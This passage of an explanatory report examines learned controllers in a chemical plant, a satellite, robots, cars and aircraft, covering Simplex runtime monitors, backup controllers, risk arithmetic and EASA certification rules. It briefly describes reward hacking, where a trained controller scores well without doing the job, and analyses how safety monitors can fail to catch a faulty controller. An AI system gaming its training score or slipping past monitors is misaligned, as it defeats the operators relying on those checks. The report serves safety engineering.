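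The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. In March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the comparison covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving across the whole column may be smaller. Staff say the controller works within 5% of the target level, and they would like to reduce that to about 2%.

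By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years, and ENEOS Materials told Control Global that the model had caused no problems. All these figures come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. The savings are plausible, because a computer can balance two valves far more often than a person. The safety record is harder to judge without figures for how often the column's alarms sounded or operators switched off the controller.

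### What stayed outside its reach

The controller could adjust two valves, within limits that engineers had written as ordinary rules. The plant kept its layers of protection: alarms, emergency shutdown equipment, and interlocks that block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could switch the controller off, and the companies had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said the model was "never the only safety barrier".

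Staff told Yokogawa that if things went wrong they could "simply stop the AI" and return to normal operation, which for these two valves had meant a person making adjustments every 15 minutes. That was a strong fallback in early 2022, when the operators had just been doing the job. It may be weaker now, because someone who joined the team in 2023 may never have set the valves by hand. Yokogawa counts the end of round-the-clock manual control as a safety benefit because it reduces the burden on operators and prevents mistakes. That is probably right while the controller is working, but Bainbridge's warning about lost skill applies if it fails and operators have to take over.

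Other plants are starting to use the same algorithm. Several learned controllers now run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary savings of 10% to 15% in steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and says the plant's safety and interlock functions remained intact. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the results when they announced the project, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*.

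On 19 November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM plant control system with AI functions as standard, as it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). According to an AI-written news summary, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the learned controller runs on the same hardware as the ordinary control loops. If so, one hardware fault could disable both the learned controller and the loops that might replace it, so a plant would still need a separate safety system.

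### A learned controller in orbit

The record is more open for InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite whose developers published its flight data. It turns by speeding up or slowing down three internal wheels. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe a neural network they trained entirely in simulation and then uploaded to control the wheels. On 30 October 2025, the network turned the satellite to a commanded direction, settling within one degree on every axis in 114 seconds.

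Unlike the simulated wheels, the real ones could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after the satellite switched them on, and their speed readings sometimes jumped. Neither problem had occurred in the network's training, but it still pointed the satellite in the right direction.

The difference affected its performance. In December the satellite repeated the same turn six times and took between 44 and 96 seconds to settle. In simulation, the same turns took less than 40 seconds.

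A separate program, the Safety Cage, monitored the wheels and the satellite's rotation and would switch the controller off if they passed set limits. The satellite would then drift without steering, which was safe because its solar panels could still collect enough power. Few industrial plants have such a convenient safe state. Each test also lasted no more than 15 minutes, so the tests are good evidence that a learned controller can cope with some surprises but little evidence about long-term reliability.

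### Behaviour that comes from training

InnoCube's ordinary controller has two main tuning numbers and a scaling factor for one axis. An engineer can calculate from its equation how it will respond to a given error. The learned controller is a file of about 105 kilobytes, mostly numbers from training. Engineers can calculate its response to any one set of readings, but they can't tell from the numbers how it will behave in general. They have to test it, and the tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

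The score used in training also shapes the controller's behaviour, sometimes in ways the designers did not want. A program may learn to score well without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. When Djebko and colleagues retrained their controller to avoid fast rotation, they also penalised abrupt changes in the wheel commands to discourage reward hacking.

A learned controller can perform well in simulation but poorly on real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Over 90 simulated days, heat cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour with the learned controller and 8.8 cents with the existing rule-based one. Over three days on the real network, heat cost 8.6 cents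 with the learned controller and 8.3 cents with the rule-based one, and the temperature shortfalls were 3.5°C and 1.1°C respectively.

Over a two-day check, the simulator's totals for gas and electricity were within about 6% of the measured values. The learned controller ran stably on the real network, so operators might not have noticed that it was doing worse than the old controller without the old controller's results for comparison. The trial covered only three days on one network, and the two controllers started from different conditions, but the result is a good reason to distrust savings that have been shown only in a simulator.

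Training on the real machine can reduce this gap. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026), a controller trained on a real actuator beat one trained only in simulation on every test signal except one, where they were about equal. But reinforcement learning involves trying actions that may turn out badly, which is hard to justify on a working butadiene column.

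### Failure without warning

Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to perform well within the range of conditions they were trained on and poorly outside it. They therefore varied the simulated satellite's moments of inertia, which determine how hard it is to turn, by up to 15% and added sensor noise and other disturbances. This widens the range of conditions a controller can handle, but the range is still limited.

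Conventional controllers have limits too. Yokogawa says advanced process control works poorly when raw materials or machinery change significantly. But engineers can often use a conventional controller's equations, and the assumptions behind them, to work out its limits. A learned controller's limits depend on everything its training covered, which is much harder to list.

Suppose a level sensor sticks, as one did at Buncefield, and a learned controller was never trained on that fault. It will normally still produce a valve setting, and nothing in that setting shows that the situation is unfamiliar. A PID controller will also respond wrongly to a stuck sensor, but engineers can predict the direction of its mistake and put the alarm and trip in the right place. A learned controller that moves several valves at once may make a mistake that nobody considered when designing the protection.

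Strange behaviour is also a poor warning sign. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that the controller sometimes makes valve movements humans would never think of, and they see these as a chance to learn. They may well be right, but an operator who has learned to accept surprising movements could take longer to recognise a wrong one. The same staff put the controller's reliability at 100%, which no machine achieves, and such confidence could slow them further.

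### Drift

A controller can also get worse while its software stays the same. Equipment wears out, heat exchangers become dirty and owners replace parts, so the plant gradually stops matching the simulator. Engineers call this drift. Drift also affects conventional loops, but retuning a PID loop may mean changing only two or three numbers. For a learned controller, according to Lademann and colleagues, it may mean adapting the simulator and repeating the training.

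The evidence from Yokkaichi on drift is unclear. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant during the shutdown. The company later reported that a new, more stable version started running in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both statements could be true if engineers replaced a model that still worked, but then the year of operation does not show how long the old model would have lasted in the modified plant.

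Each retrained version is in effect a new controller, and a good record for the old version is only partial evidence that the new one will work well. The staff at Yokkaichi sensibly keep the option of going back to the previous model if a new one doesn't work. This protects them against a bad update, but not against changes in the plant that affect both versions.

### Savings near the limits

Owners often save money by running a process closer to its limits. Yokogawa says that advanced process control reduces swings, which lets a plant run closer to its performance limits. The same reasoning applies to any steadier controller, learned or not.

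Suppose a tank's level must stay below 90% and the controller lets it swing by five percentage points either way. The owner can set the target no higher than 85%. If a better controller reduces the swing to two points, the owner can raise the target to 88%. If that controller then fails and the level rises from the target by one point a minute, operators have two minutes before it reaches the limit, instead of five. The owner could instead keep the target at 85% and gain extra safety margin, but would give up some of the savings.

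A learned controller may also learn on its own to operate closer to a limit. The Darmstadt controller's score combined operating costs with penalties for temperature deviations, wear and other problems. If designers set the penalty for deviations too low, the controller can score better by saving money and allowing more of them. Fixed limits outside the learned model, like those at Yokkaichi, are therefore important, but they don't restore the response time lost by setting a higher target.

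### How a non-critical controller can raise the risk

Engineers might grade a learned controller as non-critical because an alarm and an independent trip protect the plant if it fails. That grade can hide how much the plant's safety still depends on the controller. The petrol tank in the earlier calculation just met its target of one accident in 10,000 years with 0.1 upsets a year, one missed alarm in ten and one failed trip in 100, so it would miss the target if the controller caused more frequent upsets.

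Suppose a learned controller replaces the conventional one and causes an upset every two years. The alarm, the trip and the operators stay the same.

0.5 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year

The accident rate is five times the target. Suppose the operators also miss half the alarms because the controller handles everything on ordinary days and they get out of practice.

0.5 per year × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025 per year

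This is one accident in 400 years, or 25 times the target, even though the safety system has not changed. By contrast, a steadier controller that causes an upset only once in 50 years would cut the risk to a fifth of the target, and would still meet the target if operators missed half the alarms. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any plant.

| Illustrative case | Upsets per year | Alarms missed | Accidents per year | Compared with target |
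|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.1 | 10% | 0.0001 | Equal |
| Learned controller, more upsets | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0005 | 5 times |
| More upsets, operators out of practice | 0.5 | 50% | 0.0025 | 25 times |
| Learned controller, fewer upsets | 0.02 | 10% | 0.00002 | One fifth |
| Fewer upsets, operators out of practice | 0.02 | 50% | 0.0001 | Equal |

The trip fails one time in 100 in every row. In the worst case, upsets that operators fail to stop reach the trip once every four years, compared with once a century under the conventional controller. To meet the target again without improving the controller or the operators, the owner would need a trip that fails no more than once in 2,500 demands, which is safety integrity level 3, one grade higher than before. Changing a supposedly non-critical controller can therefore require a better safety system.

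Even the worst case may be too optimistic, because the multiplication is valid only if the operators' mistakes are independent of the cause of the upset. A learned controller is most likely to fail in unusual conditions, such as a sensor fault or a strange mixture of raw materials, and those conditions also confuse operators.

Under IEC 61511, a company would still have to assume about 0.09 dangerous failures a year for the steadier controller, so a formal analysis would leave out most of the real reduction in risk. That caution is reasonable while learned controllers have such short records.

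The record at Yokkaichi fits the optimistic case, but four years is too short to confirm it. If upsets happened at random once every two years on average, a controller would have about a 14% chance of running for four years without one. A single column would have to run for about 30 years without an upset to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one every ten years. Data from many columns would accumulate faster, provided the controllers and plants were similar enough to compare.

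Smaller disturbances, such as the level passing its normal range or an operator correcting a valve, can give the owner an earlier warning because they happen often enough to count over a few months. The owner can record them before and after installing the learned controller, and use unannounced simulator drills to measure how many alarms operators miss. If either number rises, the owner should redo the risk calculation before moving the process closer to its limits.

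## Can a simple automatic backup replace the human fallback?

An operator who is out of practice may need ten minutes to take over from a failed learned controller, and some processes do not allow that much time. A second automatic controller can take over much faster. In the Simplex architecture, the best-known design of this kind, a runtime monitor checks a controller that nobody fully trusts and switches to a simple, verified backup controller while the backup can still help. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance.

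*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors, who published it in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers originally wanted a way to test new, complicated controllers on equipment that could do harm.

### How Simplex works

The main controller handles normal operation and can be as complex as its designers want. The backup is kept simple so that engineers can prove how it will behave, and it may perform much worse. At Yokkaichi, ordinary PID loops could not control the distillation column well enough for production, but a backup there would only have to keep the column safe.

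A typical cycle lasts a fraction of a second:

1. The main controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the system would reach by carrying out that command.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from that state, the command goes to the valve or motor.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes control.
5. The backup keeps control until the system is well clear of danger. The main controller then resumes, or waits until a person allows it to.

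The recoverable set contains all the states from which the backup can keep the system within its limits and bring it to a safe condition. A car heading for a wall 20 metres away at 100 kilometres an hour is already outside this set, because its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup while the system is still inside the set, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

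Nesti and colleagues tested a simple automatic backup on a pole that a motor has to keep upright. The main controller was a neural network with 769 adjustable numbers, and the backup was a formula with four. A monitor combined the angles and speeds of the pole and its supporting arm into a score, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the estimated edge of the set of recoverable states. The backup took over at 1, and the network got control back only after the score fell to 0.1. Without that gap, the two controllers might have swapped constantly. In one test, after a hard push, the network was driving the pole towards a fall, and the backup steadied it.

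To save time, this monitor used the pole's current state and skipped the prediction in step 2. Nesti and colleagues never saw this cause a failure, and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. They acknowledge that, in general, a single bad command could push a system out of the recoverable set before the next check.

### Where to set the switch on a tank

For a tank, engineers can work out the switching point by hand. Suppose the limit is 100% full and the level can rise by 2 percentage points a minute. The monitor checks the level every half minute, and the backup needs three minutes to close the valve. To be cautious, they assume that liquid flows in at the full rate until the valve has shut.

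The backup can recover from any level up to 94%, because another 6 percentage points will flow in while the valve closes. But the level can rise a full point between checks, so the switch must come at 93%.

100 − 2 × (3 + 0.5) = 93%

The threshold is much lower if the fallback is a person who needs ten minutes to notice the problem, work out what to do and close the valve.

100 − 2 × (10 + 0.5) = 79%

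In normal operation, the main controller has to keep the level below the threshold, so relying on the person leaves another 14% of the tank's capacity unused.

If the sensor can read up to 2 points too low, a reading of 93% could mean a real level of 95%, which is too high for the backup to recover from. So both thresholds have to fall by 2 points, to 91% and 77%.

An error in the fill rate, by contrast, changes the person's threshold more than the automatic backup's. If liquid can actually enter at 3 points a minute, the automatic backup's threshold falls by 3.5 points and the person's by 10.5. A slower fallback therefore depends more on an accurate estimate of how quickly conditions can worsen.

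The monitor may also need almost a full interval to finish each check. In that case, under a rule given by Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, the monitor must look ahead by the time needed to stop plus two check intervals. For the tank, that lowers both thresholds by another point.

| Assumptions | Automatic backup (3 minutes) | Person (10 minutes) |
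|---|---|---|
| Accurate sensor, instant calculation | 93% | 79% |
| Sensor may read 2 points low | 91% | 77% |
| Sensor may read 2 points low, calculation takes up to half a minute | 90% | 76% |
| Accurate sensor, instant calculation, fill rate of 3 points a minute | 89.5% | 68.5% |

These margins work only if engineers know the largest possible error. If the level sensor sticks, as the one at Buncefield did, the monitor may never switch. The monitor therefore needs a sensor that the main controller does not use.

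For this tank, Simplex is very similar to the independent overfill trip that fuel depots already use. A plant that has such a trip gains little by adding a monitor and backup that share its sensor and valve, and it should not count them as another layer of protection. Simplex is more useful for equipment that can't just be stopped, such as the balanced pole, or when the owner wants the main controller to resume without a full shutdown.

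### A robot that strayed eleven metres

In the tank calculation, the engineer knows the fill rate, but a real machine can differ from the equations that describe it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested what happens then, using a wheeled robot intended for jobs such as parcel delivery. The robot had to stay within one metre of its planned path. The backups were two versions of a standard path-following formula, and the system selected a new command 20 times a second. To imitate a failing main controller, the researchers reversed its steering.

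They first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to calculate the recoverable set. Looking one step ahead, a twentieth of a second, was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of the path in all 4,000 runs. With the same setting, the real robot strayed more than 11 metres from the path. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays.

The researchers then made the monitor look further ahead, so that it switched earlier. The table combines their results for the real robot on circular paths of three sizes, with each backup alone and with both.

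| Look-ahead | Backup interventions | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The last row is encouraging, but 70 interventions is a small sample. If the failure rate were still three in 129, as it was with a half-second look-ahead, there would be about a one in five chance that all 70 would succeed. The smaller deviations are better evidence that the longer look-ahead helped.

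Finally, the researchers installed a neural network that had learned to drive from recordings of a person controlling the robot. They set the look-ahead to 0.6 seconds and ran the robot three times on an urban test track. It never strayed more than 0.41 metres. Excluding the start and end of each run, the backup stepped in about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, so the protection reduced performance only slightly. But three short interventions are little evidence about rare failures. The researchers had also chosen the look-ahead by experiment, and Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a threshold set by testing is not a formal guarantee.

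### A rover in a corridor

Nesti and colleagues also tested a rover, which a neural network steered along a corridor about 20 metres long. The network had learned the task in simulation by reinforcement learning. A separate monitor measured the distance to walls and obstacles with a lidar, a laser scanner. As the distance shrank, the monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and then stopped it.

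When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. The researchers then simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more, probably because the network had never driven it that fast, but the speed limits kept it off the walls and it finished the course.

In ordinary runs the monitor barely reduced the rover's performance, because the network never commanded more than 1 metre a second. However, the researchers had made the safety zones at the rover's sides smaller than those in front, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. The smaller zones worked because the network's normal speed was low enough, but an owner who raised that speed would have to test them again.

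A person still had to acknowledge an emergency stop before the network could drive again, but this is much easier than taking control in time to avoid a wall.

The researchers ran the network and the safety software on one chip and used a program called a hypervisor to keep them apart. This separation can contain a software fault or an attack on the network's side, but a chip failure could disable both. The design also took considerable engineering work. For example, they had to divide the rover's sensors and connections between the two sides, and needed several attempts to get the two communicating properly.

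### When the perception is learned too

The robot and the rover had monitors that did not depend on a neural network for perception. A self-driving car often uses learned perception to detect other vehicles, and if it misses one, the rest of the software may work correctly but steer as if that vehicle weren't there. Bansal and colleagues used a driving simulator to test a backup for this kind of failure.

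Their main system was a neural network that used cameras and lidar to perceive the road and drive. The safety layer used a simpler geometric method to find obstacles in the lidar data. The researchers could calculate how tall an obstacle at a given distance had to be for this method to always detect it. They used this to derive a maximum speed at which the car could always stop in time. If the network missed a dangerous obstacle, the safety layer braked.

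The researchers simulated missed obstacles by recording the network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They ran each arrangement ten times with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with one in the next lane. One version of the safety layer treated everything nearby as a threat. Another used the network's own lane detection to judge whether an obstacle was in the way.

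| Arrangement | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle in next lane | Average time when finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| With safety layer | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| With safety layer and learned lane detection | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

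The safety layer prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car in nine of ten runs in which the obstacle was not in the car's way. Lane detection reduced these needless stops to three, though the runs that finished still took about 44% longer than with the network alone. In a separate simulator, the safety layer could send information about an obstacle to the planning software, so that it could plan a way round. The car then finished 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane.

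Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence, since a system that failed one time in ten would pass the same test about 35% of the time. The calculation of which obstacles the safety layer must detect is stronger evidence, but it assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. It also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, but not for those crossing its path.

Using the learned lane detection also makes the safety layer less independent of the network. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, and because a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe anyway. But by their own formula, it raises the chance of an accident when lane detection and obstacle detection fail at once. Suppose bad lane information alone causes an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle always causes one unless the safety layer acts,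 and bad lane information disables the safety layer half the time. If both detections fail, the chance of an accident is 20% with the original safety layer, 60% when it uses the learned lanes, and 100% with no safety layer.

These percentages are illustrative, but the two failures may well happen together. The same neural network produces both outputs from the same sensors, so glare or an unfamiliar road could affect both. The original version stops the car too often, but it is easier to defend as a safety layer that is supposed to work when the network fails.

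### Does the learned controller still need certification?

Simplex appeals to designers partly because they can concentrate on proving the monitor and the backup, which are much simpler than a neural network. Zheng and colleagues describe the design as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can use its abilities, but it keeps control only while the safety conditions hold. Some safety claims then don't depend on the network being correct.

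The network may still need certification, because the argument depends on a model of the system that is accurate enough to predict when the backup will be too late. Jäger and colleagues' robot shows how wrong a monitor can be when its model is inaccurate. A milder version of the problem occurred in a test on a full-size aircraft. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) fitted a safety program to a modified F-16 fighter and asked the pilot to try to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. As the aircraft approached a limit, the program gradually mixed the pilot's commands with those for a level turn, the backup manoeuvre.

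The program passed all 14 flight tests in September 2024. The g-force sometimes went slightly over its limit because the model simplified how the aircraft responds to commands. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits. These are small faults, and a wider margin would probably fix the first. But some tests caused rapid losses of speed, which the program did not control. A monitor protects only against the hazards its designers included, and a human pilot was there to deal with the rest. If a learned controller had been flying, the designers would have needed separate evidence that it could manage the aircraft's speed.

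The monitor also needs reliable sensors. This is harder to achieve when the only useful information comes from a camera and a neural network, as it may when an aircraft has to locate a runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the operating conditions, those that check whether an image resembles the training data, and those that check for abnormal behaviour in the network itself. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation to detect and reject faulty estimates of the aircraft's position. Such checks can reveal a bad estimate but do not provide a good one, so the backup needs another way to locate the runway, or a way to abandon the landing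 without locating it.

The backup must also work in any situation the main controller may put the system in. Engineers can check this thoroughly for a simple machine. The calculation for each of the delivery robot's backups took about 100 minutes on a laptop, using a model with only two quantities, the robot's distance from the path and its heading. The work grows very quickly as quantities are added. If engineers checked ten values of each, two quantities would give 100 combinations and six would give a million.

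Henzinger and colleagues reduce this work by checking only the states that the system could reach soon. They simulated one satellite approaching another, with a neural network marking which states were safe. The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well within the 100 milliseconds between commands. But one of the networks was known to be faulty, and the monitor found the fault in only five of 323 runs when it looked four seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that a backup may act too late if the system is already close to an unsafe state when the monitor finds a problem.

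A weak backup makes the system less useful. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three similar methods, points out that all three assess the main controller only by what the backup could do next. A learned controller might have a safe way through a gap, but the monitor will block it if the backup could not recover from partway through. Owners who find these interruptions expensive may be tempted to loosen the limits, so a better backup can be worth its cost even if it rarely acts.

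The learned controller's reliability still matters. No backup works every time, so, as with the trip on the petrol tank, needing it more often means more accidents. The owner therefore needs testing and records to show how often the controller needs the backup. It seems reasonable not to require proof that the controller is safe against a hazard that the monitor and backup fully cover, but the owner still needs evidence about every hazard they leave out. Aviation guidance described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) similarly calls for assurance of the learning process as well as monitoring in operation.

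### A tank and a ship in traffic

The tank satisfies these conditions unusually well. Most of the danger depends on the level, which engineers can measure with a separate sensor. The pump and pipe limit how fast the level can rise. The backup only has to close a valve, which works equally well at any level below the threshold, and the tank can stay shut off for days. An automatic backup is clearly better at preventing an overflow than a person who has to notice an alarm and walk to a valve.

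A backup that can only close the valve replaces the operator's emergency response, but a person still has to find out afterwards why the level rose, repair the fault and restart the transfer. If the learned controller stays out of service for weeks, the plant also needs another way to run, either by hand or with a conventional controller.

A ship in traffic is much harder to protect. Its recoverable set depends on its speed, heading and rate of turn, the wind and current, the depth of the water, and the position and intentions of every ship nearby. The monitor may also depend on learned perception to find small boats that show up poorly on radar. The safety layer that Bansal and colleagues tested does not guarantee safety in crossing traffic, which is an everyday danger at sea.

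The backup has to assume something about what the other ships will do, and if it assumes the worst, it needs a lot of room. Suppose a ship needs six minutes to get out of the way of another approaching head-on. If both are making 15 knots, they get 3 nautical miles closer in that time, so the monitor must act when they are at least that far apart. Ships in busy straits often pass much closer. The John S. McCain was less than 0.3 nautical miles from the tanker when its helmsman reported the loss of steering. A monitor that always assumed the worst would interfere constantly there, but it could be wrong to assume that other ships will keep to their courses.

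In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), each small uncrewed boat had a safety program that assumed worst-case behaviour by all the others. The boats resolved their encounters more efficiently when they also followed the international collision regulations, which set out who gives way. This suggests that a ship's automatic backup would have to apply these rules, which would make it more complex and harder to verify.

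If other ships also have automatic backups, two ships could turn into each other's path even though each backup is safe among ordinary ships. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version of Simplex for several machines, and notes that engineers have to analyse how the controllers interact as well as what each one does. This analysis may be possible for a fleet with one owner, but it is much harder in a strait full of ships from different builders, most of them under human control.

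The ship may not have a safe state either, because stopping can be dangerous in a narrow channel. The backup also needs working machinery. When the Dali lost power, even a perfect steering program would not have helped until a person or another system restored the electricity.

Automatic backups can still be useful on a ship if they have narrower jobs. One could keep the engine within its limits, restore electrical power, or detect that the thrusters are not following the bridge's orders. Another could slow the ship to give the crew more time. A ship 3 nautical miles from a reef would reach it in 12 minutes at 15 knots and in 36 minutes at 5 knots, ignoring the time it takes to slow down. This would work only where slowing is safe, and the ship would still need people who can use the extra time.

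## What do current rules let learned components control?

A learned controller needs approval before it can fly, even if it has a good monitor and backup, and a plant owner may have to justify using one to a safety regulator. As of December 2026, European aviation proposals would let learned components advise people and take some actions under supervision, but would keep them out of functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Industrial guidance more readily allows a model to run a process if conventional protection surrounds it. Most of these documents are proposals or guidance, so few are binding yet.

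### Why ordinary software assurance doesn't fit

Developers of aircraft software normally follow the DO-178C standard. They write down what the software must do, break each requirement into more detailed ones, and write code to meet them. They also keep records that let a reviewer trace a requirement to its code and tests, or a line of code back to its requirement. Developers must remove code that serves no requirement unless they can justify it. A higher development assurance level (DAL) requires more thorough tests.

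This works well for an alert that sounds when an aircraft descends below a selected altitude. The requirement translates into a few lines of code that compare two numbers, and testing just above and below the threshold shows whether the code works.

The program that runs a neural network for finding runways in camera images mostly multiplies and adds, and developers can trace and test it in the usual way. A single image may exercise nearly every line of code. But the network's ability to find a wet runway at dusk depends on a large set of numbers produced by training, and no requirement explains why any of them has its particular value.

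*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes earlier research on certifying neural networks, which found that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". A network whose weights are fixed after training normally gives the same output for the same input, so the paper's additional claim that trained networks do not reliably do this is misleading. The difficulty is that a network's correct response to one image may reveal little about its response to a slightly different one.

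In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly notes that requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, and that nobody can separate that behaviour from the data and the learning process. Aviation standards also expect developers to finish and document one phase before starting the next, while machine learning teams repeatedly change the data, retrain and test again. A survey cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) identified this mismatch as a central obstacle to using AI in aviation.

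More testing cannot make up for the missing links. If failures occur at random and the tests resemble real flights, testers need about 300,000 hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours, the limit for major failures. The hazardous limit requires 30 million hours, and the catastrophic limit requires three billion, about 16 times what Boeing's 737 Next Generation fleet had flown by late 2020. Conventional software could not pass such a test either, so regulators rely on evidence of careful development. A learned model provides less of that evidence, and the gap matters most for the most critical functions.

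### What EASA wants instead

EASA's substitute is "learning assurance", which looks for evidence in the data and the training process. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest concept paper, explains the main ideas. For the runway camera, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The developers define the conditions in which the network has to work, such as the range of light, visibility, approach angles and runway markings.
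2. They collect images and show that these are correct, complete and representative of those conditions.
3. They train the network and test it on images it has not seen.
4. They install it on the aircraft's computer and check that it still behaves as it did in development.
5. Once it is in service, the operator watches for worse performance or conditions outside the declared range.

The declared conditions partly replace the link between code and requirement. An investigator can check whether the system was working within those conditions at the time, even if they cannot tell which rule produced a particular output.

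The approach depends on how well the developers describe those conditions. A data set might include many images of wet runways and many with low sun but hardly any with both. The developers would have to realise that the combination matters, because an average score across all images could hide poor performance on it.

There is also little agreement on how to produce the evidence. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA sets objectives but no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting them. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* finds that no single method is enough at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof, runtime monitors and restrictions on a system's architecture each cover only some of the objectives.

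### Levels of authority and the limit on severity

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications responding to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that this is the first of two stages, and that the second will connect these general specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic. Comments on the first stage closed in early 2026. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains.

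EASA sorts AI by how much authority it has. The table lists the agency's levels, with details from mefby and examples from *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post on the drone regulation site 120magl.

| Level | What the AI does | Who has authority | Covered by the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background | People | No |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives, for example on a weather radar | The person | Yes |
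| 1B | Suggests a decision, such as a better route | The person | Yes |
| 2A | Acts towards the person's goal, for example by adjusting the autopilot | The AI in part, and the person can override it | Yes |
| 2B | Shares goals and tasks with the person, for example in air traffic control | The AI in part, and the person can override it | Yes |
| 3A | Runs the operation and alerts a person if it needs help | The AI | No |
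| 3B | Runs the operation with nobody involved | The AI | No |

According to 120magl, the proposal's scope clause, DS.AI.010, excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI verification tools whose work no person independently checks. It does not exclude systems whose failure could be hazardous, the next grade down on an aircraft. EASA could therefore approve a learned component whose failure might kill a few people, provided the developers met the requirements for that grade.

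A severity limit works only if engineers grade the failure correctly. Boeing graded an MCAS malfunction as only major, so a learned version of MCAS would have been within EASA's limit.

What a learned component may control also depends on whether engineers grade it alone or together with the systems that protect against its failure. Suppose a network steers an aircraft on the ground, and an independent system applies the brakes before the aircraft can leave the taxiway. A network failure that might otherwise cause a serious accident might then cause only a delay. Existing practice often lets designers assign a lower DAL to one part of a system if an independent part protects against its failure. A strict reading of the exclusion would not allow this for a learned component, however good its backup.

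The proposal also bars AI that learns in operation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA explains that learning should happen offline and that developers should introduce new versions through a controlled, documented process. The aircraft then keeps flying with the version the regulator assessed. But the system can't adapt to worn parts or new conditions until somebody approves an update, so EASA also wants operators to monitor its performance.

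The specifications mainly cover supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a data set. Reinforcement learning, which produced the controllers at Yokkaichi and on the InnoCube satellite, is left for a later stage.

### The June 2026 concept paper

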